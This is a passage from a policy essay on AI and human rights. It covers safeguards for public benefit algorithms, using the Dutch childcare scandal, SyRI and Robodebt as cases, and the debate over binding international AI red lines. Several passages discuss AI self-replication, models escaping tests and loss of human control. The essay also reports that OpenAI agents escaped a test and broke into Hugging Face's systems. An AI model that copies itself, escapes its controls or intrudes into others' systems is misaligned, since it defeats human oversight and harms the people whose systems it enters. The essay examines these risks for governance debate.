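| Non-discrimination | The software wrongly selects migrants four times as often as others | Serious; very likely; hard for one family to prove | Remove nationality and postcode, then test again |
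| Privacy | The city combines records on 50,000 households | Moderate; certain to happen | Use only income and rent records, and delete them after a year |
| Fair procedure | Households cannot find out why the city chose them | Serious; likely; reversible if caught early | State the reasons in the first letter |

If each of the 500 overpaid households gets €300 a month too much, continuing the payments for the two months costs the city an extra €300,000, much of which it can recover later. Suspending the payments would withhold €1.8 million from the other 1,500 households, assuming an average benefit of €600 a month.

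After planning these measures, the team reconsiders whether to deploy the software. Suppose that without nationality and postcode it finds 400 overpaid households instead of 500, and still wrongly selects migrants twice as often as others. Suppose also that the reminder and an ordinary comparison with payroll records would deal with 350. The city should then drop the software, because it catches only 50 more households and creates a disparity that the city cannot explain.

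HUDERIA users make this decision partly by weighing benefits against risks. They also have to ask whether the use is compatible with human rights at all, and unjustified discrimination is not, however much money the software saves. A city that went ahead would need to repeat the assessment whenever the data, the software or the benefit rules changed.

### Buying the system and telling the public

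Many agencies buy such software from a company. The Working Group found that public buyers often know much less than sellers about how a system works, have little time to question a seller's claims, and depend on a few large developers. Agencies can best correct this while negotiating the contract, because a company that wants the sale will accept conditions it could refuse later. Chile uses standard tender terms to ask suppliers for measures of statistical fairness and analyses of bias, and the EU proposed model contract clauses in 2023. The imaginary city should insist on receiving the error rates for each group, a list of the data the software uses, and permission to show both to a court.

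Without such a clause, the supplier may claim that these are trade secrets. In its advice to businesses that buy AI, the Working Group says algorithmic transparency should take precedence over such claims, especially where the risk to human rights is high. The argument is at least as strong for governments, since a person who has lost a benefit can't switch to another welfare office. A judge or an independent expert can examine code in confidence, which protects the supplier's fair interest in keeping it from competitors. A benefit recipient mostly needs to know which facts counted against her.

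A public register lists the systems that an authority uses and what it uses them for, so journalists and lawyers can find systems that the people affected have never heard of. The Dutch government opened a register in 2022, and Estonia, Germany and the United Kingdom are among the states that have set one up or are working on it. But a register can omit most systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in the central government and found only 5% of them in the register.

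According to the Working Group, authorities often disclose their use of AI in low-risk sectors but reveal little or nothing about its use in defence and intelligence. The EU's AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in its public database.

### Review, explanation and appeal

Human oversight means an official can check and change a system's result before it hurts anybody. The official therefore needs time, training, the authority to disagree and the reasons behind the result. The Council of Europe warns of an "illusory" sense of oversight, in which an official supervises only in name while the system does most of the work. The Working Group considers some automated decisions undesirable even with a human reviewer.

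The next safeguard is notice, since people can't object to a decision without knowing that software had a part in it. Canada's federal government requires its agencies to give this notice before the decision. An explanation should then contain something the person can dispute. A score of 83 out of 100 gives a family nothing to dispute. But if the family's letter lists the €1,900 an employer paid the mother in March and the €900 she declared, she can reply that the employer paid two months at once.

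The right to contest a decision does little to help someone whose benefits stop immediately and whose appeal takes six months. Payments should therefore normally continue until someone who had no part in the original decision has reviewed the evidence. A bill in the Philippines would go further and let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable.

### Three systems that went wrong

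Dutch tax officials had almost none of these safeguards in place when they began scoring childcare benefit applications for risk of error in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from experience and gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family. An official then reviewed the file but could not see why the score was high. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer.

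The authorities could demand back all the benefit a family had received, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros, just because of a missing signature. If a family labelled as fraudulent owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the family could no longer repay in instalments. The tax authorities were under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection.

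The scoring model was AI by any usual definition, but the €3,000 threshold was a simple rule, and the harsh repayment policy would have ruined families even without software. So Amnesty International does not blame the model for all the harm. The clearest missing safeguard was an impact assessment. Nobody had studied the model's effects on human rights before the authorities started using it. Parents also lacked an explanation and a reviewer who understood the score.

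The practice ended only after pressure from parents, whistle-blowers, lawyers, journalists, politicians and the national ombudsman. It became a public scandal in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The data protection authority officially established that nationality had influenced the scores only in July 2020, seven years after the model was introduced.

In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped a different system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which Dutch authorities used to detect welfare fraud. Residents of the neighbourhoods where the authorities used it were not automatically told that it had examined them. The main missing safeguards were this notice and a way for outsiders to check how the software worked.

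It is unclear whether SyRI was AI. The government told the court that the software did not teach itself but would not disclose the risk model, so the judges could not verify this. Civil society groups and a trade union helped bring the case, and the UN's expert on extreme poverty supported it with a brief. Their involvement mattered because people who do not know a system has scored them are unlikely to sue.

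Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts without AI. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose a man earns A$19,500 in the first half of the year, loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives him a fictitious income of A$750 in each of those fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, he appears to have been overpaid A$300 each time, and the agency bills him for A$3,900.

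Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year. The automated version processed up to 20,000 a week and left people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Human review was the most obvious missing safeguard, but the scheme also lacked a legal basis, as government lawyers had warned in 2014.

Some people won tribunal appeals from 2017 onwards. The agency did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a defeat would have set a precedent, and it kept using the method for everyone else. The agency stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, days before the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one woman, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. By then the agency had demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government later refunded the money and paid A$112 million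 to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Only the childcare model was clearly AI, so safeguards that apply only to AI might not cover the other systems. The Working Group uses a common definition under which an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output. Robodebt made no such inference because it applied a rule that officials had written in advance. An agency could build a similar system and argue that it needed no AI impact assessment. It would be safer for the safeguards to depend on how a decision affects people, whatever technique produced it.

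### Remedy in practice

A person who wants a remedy must discover that an AI system affected her and then prove it. The Working Group found that harm from AI is hard to document and quantify, and that the bodies that hear complaints often lack money and powers. It recommends shifting the burden of proof to the authority or company, so that a welfare office, for example, would have to show that its decision was right. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare recipients had to prove that they did not owe the debts the government claimed.

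The Netherlands' extensive effort to compensate parents harmed in the childcare benefits scandal shows how hard it is to repair harm on this scale. Every recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000. According to the government's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), it had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025, and the average payment was about €40,400. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion. Little more than €1.7 billion went to those payments, and the rest covered other expenses such as debt relief, money for the children and administration.

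The process has been slow and often inaccurate. A quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom a fuller review later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. Courts set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them, or nearly four in five. At the end of 2025 it still had 8,703 objections to deal with. About 19,000 parents had applied for further damages by March 2026, and the office had settled the claims of 3,300. The government hopes to finish at the end of 2027, about seven years after it announced the €30,000 payments.

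A flat sum spares parents from having to prove every loss, which helps when the dispute goes back ten years. But it inevitably gives some people more than they lost and others less, and those with larger losses still need an individual assessment. Amnesty International objected in 2021 that the scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination. The Dutch experience supports the Council of Europe's order of preference, in which avoiding harm comes first and compensation last, because a payment in 2026 cannot give a family back the home it lost a decade ago.

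### Do the safeguards become paperwork?

Critics doubt that more forms and reviewers would have prevented these failures. Australian officials had a legal warning about Robodebt and went ahead anyway. Officials using HUDERIA could do the same, because the team that wants the system can choose the rating method, skip the consultation and decide how much risk is acceptable. Agencies often do no assessment at all. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems. There is less evidence about the quality of the assessments that do exist, partly because agencies publish few of them.

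The best reply is the case of Smart Check, a model Amsterdam developed to screen welfare applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project in 2025. The city tested the model for bias and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, which opposed the plan. An early version wrongly flagged migrants too often. The developers corrected this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

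An assessment can stop a system. Amsterdam's did because the city measured what happened in real use and its politicians, who had seen in the childcare scandal what could go wrong, accepted the result. An agency that only fills in a form before launch would not have discovered that the bias had changed direction.

Stronger evidence supports the criticism of human reviewers. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the results of an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. Their own prejudices also affected their choices, so removing the AI would not have made the decisions fair.

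Working conditions can make this worse. An official who has to clear 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. She will probably also get more blame for releasing one fraudster than for delaying ten honest families, so agreeing with the software is the safe choice for her.

An agency can test whether its reviewers make any difference. In the imaginary city's trial, three quarters of the households the software flagged had received the right amount, so good reviewers should clear about 1,500 of the 2,000. If they uphold 95% of the software's flags, the review has failed. The city could also mix in randomly chosen files, hide all the scores and see whether the reviewers reach different conclusions.

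In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. A less drastic option is to give somebody outside the agency the power to stop a system, and the Working Group recommends independent oversight. Its report includes an example from Denmark, where the data protection authority suspended the use of Google's Chromebooks and Workspace software in Helsingør's primary schools in 2022 because the municipality had not dealt with the risk that personal data would pass to Google.

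## The case for binding international red lines

Supporters of binding red lines accept that agencies may use most AI systems if safeguards such as impact assessments, appeals and compensation limit the harm. But they want to ban a short list of extreme uses regardless of safeguards. For example, they would forbid a general to let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, even with testing and review. They want these bans in a treaty because a government can drop its own policy when it becomes inconvenient.

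### The Global Call and later appeals

The best-known version of this position is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at a UN meeting in New York on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the policy non-profit The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By mid-2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed.

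The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Mary Robinson, who held Türk's post from 1997 to 2002; and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but their companies did not sign. China's Z.ai is the only well-known developer that signed as a company. No serving head of government signed, which is a weakness in an appeal for a treaty.

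The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Fifteen months is very little time for that. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, 17 years after negotiators began serious work on it. The organisers seem to have known this, because they set an easier goal for the same date in their answers to common questions. Under that goal, either the General Assembly would invite states to negotiate, or a group of willing ministers would start the negotiations themselves.

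The organisers also proposed a body to check compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. It would test AI systems from any company or country and develop standard audits, while national regulators would license developers and punish violations. The history of weapons treaties suggests why the organisers want compliance checked. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But they can miss weapons that a state does not declare, and Syria used chemical weapons after it joined.

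The appeal does not list any red lines. Its organisers give examples separately and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. When a critic complained online that the lines were the central question, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, pointed to these examples. He granted that some red lines that other people propose are "pretty useless" and that a few might do harm. At least one of the organisers' examples, a limit on self-replication, is older than the campaign. Chinese and Western scientists called for it in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

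The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, took a broader position in March 2026. Five of them and eleven researchers and public figures signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). The signatories reject the claims that technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They don't use the term "red lines", and they are as worried about the water and electricity that data centres consume as about weapons. The Elders support a legally binding agreement on weapons, however. At least seven of the sixteen signatories had also signed the Global Call, so the two appeals are not independent evidence of support.

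Serving leaders partly supported this approach in September 2026. The prime minister of Norway, the German chancellor and twenty other leaders and ministers were the first to sign *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. It calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to "explore" an international institution that would set standards, help with verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Convening states is much weaker than a ban, because a government could attend the meeting without changing its policy.

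Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and others responded in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). A year after the Global Call, they put a limit on recursive self-improvement ahead of all others. They want governments to restrict this process, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, until it can be done safely. They wrote that Türk had already asked companies to limit it. They object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders verify. They also asked governments to open negotiations "now", which suggests that none had begun three months before the deadline.

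Some campaigners want more than red lines, which would let developers continue any work that does not cross them. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium, which would stop work on frontier AI altogether, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

### The proposed limits and the rights at stake

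The limits below come from the Global Call's examples. The last column separates binding law from recommendations and political statements.

| Proposed limit | Kind | Rights most at stake | Already in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Use | Privacy, free expression, assembly | Partly. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans arbitrary interference with privacy; UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against mass surveillance is not binding |
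| Social scoring | Use | Equality, privacy, social security | In the EU. UNESCO's recommendation also opposes it |
| Lethal decisions without human control | Use | Life | No specific ban. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters |
| Impersonating a human | Use, or behaviour if the model must never claim to be human | Privacy, freedom of opinion | In some places. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and fraud laws cover some cases |
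| AI control of nuclear launches | Use | Life | No treaty. The United States and China made a political statement in 2024 |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Capability and behaviour | Life, health | Partly. Treaties ban the weapons and helping others to get them, but do not mention AI models |
| Self-replication | Capability and behaviour | Life, security, privacy | No specific ban. Hacking laws punish people who break into computers |
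| Loss of human control, such as a system that nobody can shut down | Capability and behaviour | Potentially all, starting with life | No ban. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks |

Existing laws mostly restrict what people do with AI, while the international debate is largely about what models can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the binding bans in twenty jurisdictions with the six areas on which the campaign's workshops converged: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons. The largest group of existing bans, on surveillance, falls outside all six. A treaty would therefore add most in the last three rows of the table. For surveillance and social scoring, it would mainly extend rules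 that some countries already have.

The organisers present the six areas as a sign of consensus because the same ones came up at every workshop, but they also chose the subject and invited the participants, which weakens this evidence. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (The Future Society, 2026) reports that 76 experts at a session in London in December 2025 discussed a separate group of limits concerning human rights and justice, including possible bans on AI that decides criminal sentences or monitors people for their political beliefs. The summary of six areas omits these limits, although they are the closest to the work of the UN human rights office.

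UNESCO's non-binding recommendation shows why campaigners want binding rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines emphasises that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted the recommendation, which calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time, but China was, and it still runs one of the largest public surveillance systems in the world.

The limit on nuclear command has unusual political support, because the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Vatican adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which The Elders published. Neither the agreement nor the declaration is binding, and the agreement does not cover the other nuclear-armed states.

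### What a red line has to specify

A usable red line has to state what act it prohibits, who must obey it, how inspectors would detect a breach, which exceptions apply and what happens to violators. A sentence such as "AI must stay under human control" specifies none of these, so it is of little use to a prosecutor. Even the proposed nuclear limit has two versions. The Global Call's examples include a ban on delegating launch authority to an AI, which restricts how AI is used. Some experts at the London session wanted to prohibit any AI system capable of triggering a launch by itself, which could include a very good hacking tool even if no army had connected it to a missile.

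*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how to define a red line more precisely. Regulators would first mark what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This is difficult for "power-seeking", since a model might request more computing power just to finish a job for its user. It should be easier for self-replication, because copying involves identifiable actions.

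The Global Call's example would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems that can replicate themselves "without explicit human authorization". Those words leave a gap. When demand rises, a cloud service may automatically start 50 more copies of a model, and no human approves each one. Here are two fuller drafts, with invented numbers:

| | Limit on use | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Ordering an AI system to copy itself onto a computer whose owner has not agreed, or knowingly letting it do so | Releasing a model that, in an agreed test, copies itself to an outside computer and starts running there in more than 1 of 100 attempts |
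| Who must obey | Every person, company and public agency, including the armed forces | Anyone who trains or modifies a model above an agreed size, including the armed forces |
| Detection | Data centres log transfers of model files, and companies report any unauthorised copy within 72 hours | An independent tester examines the model before release and after every major update |
| Exceptions | Research on a sealed network, after notice to the regulator | Research at a licensed site with no internet connection |
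| Consequence | Shutdown of the copies, and a fine or prison for whoever was responsible | No release until the model passes, and a fine of 5% of yearly revenue for ignoring the result |

Both drafts solve the cloud service problem, because the owner of the service's computers has agreed to the copies. Both also need a consequence for states. For example, the other parties could stop selling AI chips to a government that does not act on a breach within 60 days.

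The two versions differ when something goes wrong. Suppose a criminal tells a model to spread across hacked computers. He breaks the limit on use, but the company that built the model does not. Under the limit on capability, the company should never have released that model, so the criminal should not get the chance. If a model instead escapes during a test, and nobody ordered the copying or knowingly allowed it, nobody has broken the limit on use. A limit on use alone would therefore miss a case close to the kind of escape that worried Türk. The limit on capability would cover it if the drafters applied the test before internal use as well as before release.

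However, a model that manages a hospital's servers well would probably fail the capability test, because copying large files and starting programs are ordinary parts of that job.

The drafters could test behaviour instead. A model that can copy itself would then pass if it reliably refused to do so, even when testers tried to trick it. This would spare the hospital, but someone who stole the model's files might be able to remove the safeguards that make it refuse.

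The number of attempts matters too, because a model that never copies itself in 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 3%. A model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of failing every time. The treaty need not contain such details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which each country settled the details of inspections separately with the IAEA. Similarly, the test for self-replication could go in an annex, so that experts could improve it without renegotiating the ban.

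The most important choice in designing red lines may be who bears the burden of proof. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that developers should have to show in advance that their systems will not cross a line, as nuclear plant operators must. It concedes that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot do this. A treaty that required such proof would therefore come close to a moratorium on new frontier models.

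### Harm that nobody can undo

Fines and compensation apply only after harm has occurred. In the Dutch childcare scandal, compensation repaired the harm poorly, even though the state was rich and the victims were alive to receive it. If an engineered disease killed millions of people, or humans permanently lost control of an AI system, no payment could repair the harm. Supporters of red lines conclude that the law has to intervene before such harm occurs.

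Bankruptcy further weakens the threat of damages. If a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If it expects to earn $2 billion from the model, it gains by releasing it. A court could not change this by awarding higher damages, because the company could not pay them.

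This argument works only if the harm is irreversible and people can recognise the danger in advance. Both are plausible for a model that can explain how to make a pathogen. The argument is much weaker for social scoring, because a government can abolish the scores and restore most of what people lost. A ban on social scoring needs a different justification, such as preventing discrimination.

### Why rivals may not restrain themselves

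At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Supporters of a treaty doubt that developers will keep such promises when they face competition. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race ahead. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
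|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. A voluntary promise to hold back does not help if there is no penalty for breaking it.

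A binding rule changes the outcome when the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the gain. Here the gain is 1, so with a penalty of 5, inspectors must catch more than one breach in five. If they catch half, the expected penalty is 2.5, and the payoff from racing against a rival who holds back falls to 1.5. If they catch one in ten, the expected penalty is 0.5, and both sides still race.

The rule also fails if it binds only A, because A would get 0 and have a strong reason to leave the treaty. B would not sign if it expected to win the race and valued winning at, say, 3.5.

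The payoffs might also favor restraint more. If a disaster would hit both rivals no matter who caused it, racing alone might be worth only 2. Each would then willingly hold back as long as it was confident that the other would too. They would need inspectors to reassure them but hardly any penalties. The need for penalties therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe frontier AI to be.

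The argument supports a treaty only where the rivals are in different countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, so Congress could bind them without any other country's agreement.

There is some evidence that companies think this way. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But companies do sometimes keep a limit even when it costs them money. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites Anthropic, which insisted in early 2026 on keeping its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. However, a customer in that position can look for a less restrictive supplier unless the same rule binds all suppliers.

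In November 2026, France organised another voluntary agreement, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which includes a promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agreement contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. *Appel de Paris* (Technomedia, 2026) points out that Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although they made commitments in Seoul. Their absence shows how easily a company can stay out of the next voluntary agreement, though it does not prove that they broke their earlier commitments.

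### People who had no say

Frontier models can endanger people in every country, but two governments have most of the power over their developers. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. If American officials judge a global risk only by the danger to Americans, they ignore 96% of the people it threatens, while American companies keep far more than 4% of the profits. Even careful officials might then accept more risk than the world as a whole would.

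Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings of AI company leaders require urgent international legal efforts. The Elders similarly call AI "a shared global challenge, not a race between a handful of countries or companies".

The argument assumes that the danger crosses borders and that the people exposed to it deserve a say. A model that spreads from computer to computer clearly meets the first condition. Police cameras mostly affect the people who live near them, so this argument supports a ban on mass surveillance much less strongly.

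An agreement between the United States and China could end their AI race while leaving everyone else without a vote. A treaty meant to give other countries a say would have to let them help set the limits and require inspectors to report to them as well. Even then, those countries might not choose a ban. A poor country might prefer cheap access to the models and a guarantee of compensation.

### A rule that is easier to judge

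A balancing test leaves a lot to the judge's discretion, which is how the English Court of Appeal and OHCHR could disagree about live facial recognition. Under a flat ban, the judge would only have to decide whether the police had scanned people's faces. A ban is also harder to relax in an emergency, when a minister can always argue that the danger outweighs privacy. It lets companies know in advance what they may build, and makes it easier for rival states to detect each other's cheating.

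Red lines need clear wording to work, and several of the proposed limits are unclear. If a weapon must be under "meaningful human control", someone has to decide how long an officer must study the screen before approving a strike. The experts at the London session foresaw officers rubber-stamping whatever the machine proposes. They also found it hard to define "material" manipulation, according to The Future Society. Applying such terms requires the balancing test that a ban is meant to avoid.

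A clear ban also has to prevent more harm than it causes, because it forbids good uses along with bad ones. A flat ban on live face scanning would stop the police from using it to follow peaceful protesters, but also from using it to search a railway station for a kidnapped child.

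## The case against binding international limits

Opponents of an AI treaty object to who would write and enforce the limits or to what the limits would cost, and some doubt that limits on AI models would prevent much harm. They rarely defend the things a treaty would ban. Hardly anyone argues in public, for example, that a machine should decide when to launch nuclear missiles.

Opponents of binding international limits disagree with each other. The US government rejects international control in principle, while the heads of several AI companies want coordination that starts with companies and their home governments. Some researchers would rather make society more resilient to harm from AI. Other critics worry that poor countries would have to follow rules written elsewhere, or worry about the powers a treaty would give governments.

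### The American rejection of global governance

The Trump administration took its position well before Türk's speech. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. The White House gave more specific reasons in its AI Action Plan that July, complaining that international bodies had produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI.

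In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, offered other governments an alternative to global governance. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he urged them to see AI mainly as an opportunity and to seek "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs.

Donald Trump spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, two weeks after Türk's speech in Geneva. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology instead. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that he also compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming. He had already called the existential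 threat a "hoax" in an online post, where he also claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

A more serious objection than the insults is that American voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly but not a UN official. American courts and prosecutors already have more power over OpenAI and Anthropic than any treaty inspector is likely to get. A UN body would also let governments that censor their own citizens, such as China, which has sat on the Human Rights Council for most of the council's existence, help decide what AI may do.

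The preference for national self-government is a value, so no test of an AI system could refute it. But the argument also depends on the factual claims that the danger is exaggerated and that American law can deal with whatever danger remains. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The second is doubtful for irreversible harm, because prosecutors usually act after a crime. American law also protects people in other countries only incidentally.

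Trump's phrase also covers institutions that have little in common. A treaty would bind the United States only if two thirds of the Senate approved it. International inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants in the United States since 2000 because the country agreed to inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The sovereignty objection is much stronger against a UN agency that could give orders to American companies than against an agreement that Washington negotiates and may leave. Trump doesn't seem to oppose all international verification. At the UN in 2025, he promised to develop an AI system that would help check compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

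UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a more general reply in November, when he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and independent oversight. His examples only partly support his case, since national regulators handle most approvals of aircraft and medicines.

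### What moved after September

On 23 September 2026 Kratsios returned to the Security Council and said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This is slightly milder than his statement the year before because it leaves room for dialogue, but the principle is the same.

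American practice changed more during the same period. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a deal the Center on International Cooperation calls narrow. Türk had asked host states to make companies report serious incidents. A hotline between governments does less, because each government can report only the incidents it knows about and chooses to share.

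On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The name reflects Trump's wish to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may undersell the accord a little, since it includes external audits and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

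Two months later, American legislation had largely stalled, and Republicans in Congress were following Trump's lead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this might change when Democrats take both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may well resist. So the administration has accepted some oversight at home and a channel to Beijing, but still refuses any international body with authority over American AI.

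### Does regulation slow innovation?

Vance and Helberg both assume that regulation deprives a country of new technology. Türk rejected this argument in his open letter. According to Global Issues, his reason was that nobody should have to give up human rights for the sake of progress. A person could agree with this value judgment and still think that regulation slows innovation, so that factual claim needs its own evidence.

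Some of the best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from France, where many labour rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. If these rules discourage innovation, companies just below the threshold should be reluctant to invent something that would make them grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the share of companies that innovate drops just below the threshold, and that those companies also respond less when demand for their products rises. By fitting a model of the economy to these data, they estimated that the rules reduce French innovation by about 5.4%.

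Companies produced fewer small improvements but no fewer radical inventions, probably because a minor improvement, unlike a breakthrough, often isn't worth the cost of crossing the threshold.

A second study, by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, is closer to AI. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. About a third of the apps then disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. The drop is striking, but a count of apps doesn't measure how much privacy people gained.

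Both laws impose duties on a huge number of ordinary businesses. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would impose a duty on nine governments and cost app developers nothing. A ban on social scoring by public authorities would also cost companies nothing, except those whose business is selling the scores. The French and GDPR results are therefore very weak evidence about narrow bans on use.

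They are more relevant to limits on capability. A treaty that required tests for every model above an agreed size would create a threshold much like the French one, and some developers would probably keep their models just below it. Testing would also delay harmless uses of the larger models.

Some evidence even points the other way. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The economist Eugénie Dugoua compared research on substitutes for these chemicals with research on similar substances that the treaty did not affect, and found that patents and scientific articles on the substitutes increased sharply. The binding international ban had redirected innovation, but this can happen only if a substitute is possible. A refrigerator can use another gas, but an AI developer may not know how to build a model that is excellent at biology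 and useless for making pathogens.

### Companies and host states first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that frontier AI needs limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, which could happen too fast for people to control. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

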